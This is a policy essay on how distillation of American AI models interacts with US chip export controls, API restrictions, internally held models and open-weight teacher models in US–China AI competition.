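According to the follower argument, distillation can bring a laboratory closer to the leader but not past it, because a student model needs a teacher. Epoch AI concludes that, of the three strategies it examines, only inventing better methods gives a laboratory with little computing power a chance to overtake the leader. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University similarly warned in their paper on distilling OpenAI's o1 that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

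A laboratory can, however, distil a skill and then improve it through its own reinforcement learning and research. Whether it overtakes depends on how fast it advances once it no longer has a better teacher. Suppose the leader makes one month's worth of progress each month, and the follower makes r months' worth through its own work. If r is greater than 1, a follower that starts m months behind draws level after

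m / (r − 1) months

If the follower advances 1.1 times as fast as the leader (r = 1.1), it catches up in 70 months from a seven-month lag and in 40 months from a four-month lag. If it advances only 0.9 times as fast (r = 0.9), it never catches up by its own work. Distillation shortens the lag, but the follower also needs to advance faster than the leader, and its ability to do so depends on its own researchers, data and chips.

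Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with a tenth of the computing power can sustain a faster pace, but sees reasons they might. Scarcity leads laboratories to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computing power, and catching up makes it easier to jump ahead later. A laboratory that acquires existing skills with little computing power can also concentrate its own chips on one new idea, so it could overtake in one field while trailing in the rest.

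AI systems that help with AI research could change the pace of progress in both the United States and China. Wildeford and Bearman argue that a country that had caught up through distillation would start from a stronger position. But the amount of research AI systems can do also depends on how many copies a country can run, and the United States can run more. Epoch AI expects that leading companies could use such systems to widen their lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. Limiting how many copies China can run may therefore do more to prevent it from overtaking the United States than limiting its access to model outputs.

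### Two readings of the chip controls

Supporters and critics of the controls largely agree that the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, that Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the leaders, and that some of those laboratories appear to have distilled American models.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because a laboratory needs chips both to train models and to distil at scale. It says that people who don't know about the distillation mistake Chinese progress for proof that the controls have failed. CNAS adds that the controls limit the computing power available to train on the outputs and to deploy the resulting models. IAPS accepts that distillation partly circumvents the controls and treats action against distillation as an extra layer of defence.

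Amodei's essay took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models, but its main argument applies to distillation. He wrote that when training becomes more efficient, companies build better models rather than buy fewer chips. If a teacher's outputs triple what a laboratory gets from each chip, each chip the United States withholds deprives the laboratory of three times as much effective computing as before. The controls then protect a smaller lead, because the outputs also narrow the gap, but each additional chip matters more to the laboratory. Its chips gain this extra value only as long as it has a better model to learn from.

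The claim that chip controls limit distillation itself is weaker, because the provider's chips generate the responses and training on those responses takes little computing power. The controls have more effect on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users.

Amodei's prediction that several companies would soon stop being able to match each other's reasoning models has also fared poorly. He thought they could do so only because spending on reinforcement learning was still low, and that rising spending would end this. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still just a few months behind the American leaders on public tests, though distillation is only one possible reason.

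Sceptics draw the opposite lesson from the narrow gap. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing more efficiently. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity" and described distillation as another way to improve models when computing is scarce.

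Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, suggest that denying China computing power may have eroded the American lead by pushing China to build cheap, open models. They report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. This is weak evidence about capability, since OpenRouter's customers can choose a model for its price. Epoch AI also notes that most people who use Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter.

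Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wants to lift the controls on memory chips and restrict only the most advanced processors. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports his proposal but rejects its premise that controls have accelerated Chinese self-sufficiency.

A gap that narrowed under the controls might have narrowed faster without them. A shortage of chips also doesn't fully explain distillation, because Thinking Machines, which isn't subject to the controls, trained on a Chinese model's outputs too. If the United States lifted the controls, Chinese laboratories would probably keep distilling and would have more chips for using the results.

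The sceptics have a stronger argument about time. A follower can start learning from a capability as soon as a company sells it to anyone with an account, so chip controls may delay followers by only months. The conclusion of Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* depends on how soon AI surpasses people. A few months' delay could be decisive if that moment is close, as Amodei believed, but may not justify the lost chip sales if it is far off. People who share a view of how well distillation works can therefore reach different conclusions about chip controls.

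### Restricted chips and open APIs

Until the autumn of 2026, American policy roughly restricted chips but left APIs within reach of Chinese laboratories, often through resellers and in violation of the providers' terms. The laboratories gain most from this arrangement because they can save their own chips for work that model outputs cannot replace. The resellers also earn money from it.

Allies keep their access to American models, so distillation mainly hurts the American developers, who have less time as the only ones with a new capability. Chip restrictions, however, do create problems for allies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that Washington's policy changes disrupt planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. The Trump administration scrapped President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and later relaxed the limits on some advanced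 chips, including Nvidia's H200.

One sign that distillation is offsetting the controls would be that Chinese models stay the same distance behind the frontier while the gap in computing power grows. Smuggled chips could make that gap look larger than it is, so the providers' records would be an important check. They could help show whether Chinese models improve most in the skills for which their developers had just been collecting outputs.

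### Restrictions on both

The United States moved towards restricting both in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new Commerce rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips through intermediaries. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if a data centre starts using them to supply a Chinese company above the threshold. It now also requires licences to ship certain chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

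American developers gain time if the restrictions hold. Zhipu had hoped to finish training its delayed GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and release it by the end of the year. The new limits on computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. But when only some providers impose restrictions, customers go to others, as *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes.

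Data centres in Asia have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The Business Times also reports that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November. The loss of Chinese customers could be one reason for the fall, but one month's price change is not enough to establish that.

Cutting off whole groups of API users does much more harm. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because there was a possible way to bypass the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the episode damaged trust abroad even though the government reversed the order. They add that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories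 were born abroad, so a ban on foreign nationals could also lock many engineers out of their own company's models.

Graylin and Rosenwasser present three foreign model announcements as responses to the order, including Zhipu's release of GLM-5.2 the next day. A laboratory cannot train a model overnight, so the order probably influenced the marketing more than the models.

If the restrictions work, laboratories that lose access to both chips and teacher models should fall further behind than those that lose only one. Zhipu built its smaller GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, scarcity may have led to the efficiency that sceptics predict.

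### The best models kept for internal use

A leading company could keep its best model for its own researchers, so rivals would have no outputs to collect. If it waited six months before selling the model, a follower four months behind the released version would be ten months behind the internal one. The company would gain most if the model sped up its research, because it could use the extra time to build an even better one.

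It would also give up the revenue that pays for training, and a competitor with a similar model could win its customers by selling first. Allies would lose access along with China. A government that wanted every leading company to hold back might have to compensate or compel them.

Secrecy would also give incomplete protection if the company used its internal model to train the products it sells, as Lambert believes Anthropic did with unreleased versions of Opus. Chinese laboratories could then train their own models on the products' outputs and gain some of the internal model's skills, though later and probably less well.

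Public benchmarks would not show the real gap in this case. Longer delays between the end of a model's training and its release would be better signs, as would heavy spending on computing without comparable new products. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could measure the gap directly.

### Strong open-weight teachers

If anyone can download a strong teacher model, closing an American API protects only the skills that model lacks. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, so those are mostly the newest skills.

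Smaller developers everywhere, including in the United States, gain from free teacher models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, cites a count in which the share of new open-model adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. American companies can lawfully train on the outputs of many Chinese models, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid them to use their models' outputs to train competing models.

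The leading Chinese laboratories gain less from open-weight models if they publish the best ones themselves. They can learn from each other's models, but not the skills that only American models have. If they lost access to American outputs, the best open-weight models might also improve more slowly. If an American company published a leading model's weights, Chinese laboratories could learn those skills from it, and the United States would have to rely on chip controls alone.

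Open-weight models reduce what closed providers can charge, and they give allies an alternative to American services. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model builds on Qwen. That alternative may not last. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

Sequoia proposes that American laboratories license their models' outputs as training data to verified Western and allied companies. The licences would take effect some time after each model's release and exclude the most sensitive biological and cyber skills. Licensing would bring in revenue and reduce allies' dependence on China. But if a licensed company published its model's weights, Chinese laboratories could distil the same skills from that model without needing an account with an American laboratory.

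Grey-market sales could indicate whether open-weight teachers had become good enough. If Chinese laboratories bought fewer American outputs even though access was still cheap, and their models kept improving at the same rate, they would probably have found adequate teachers elsewhere.
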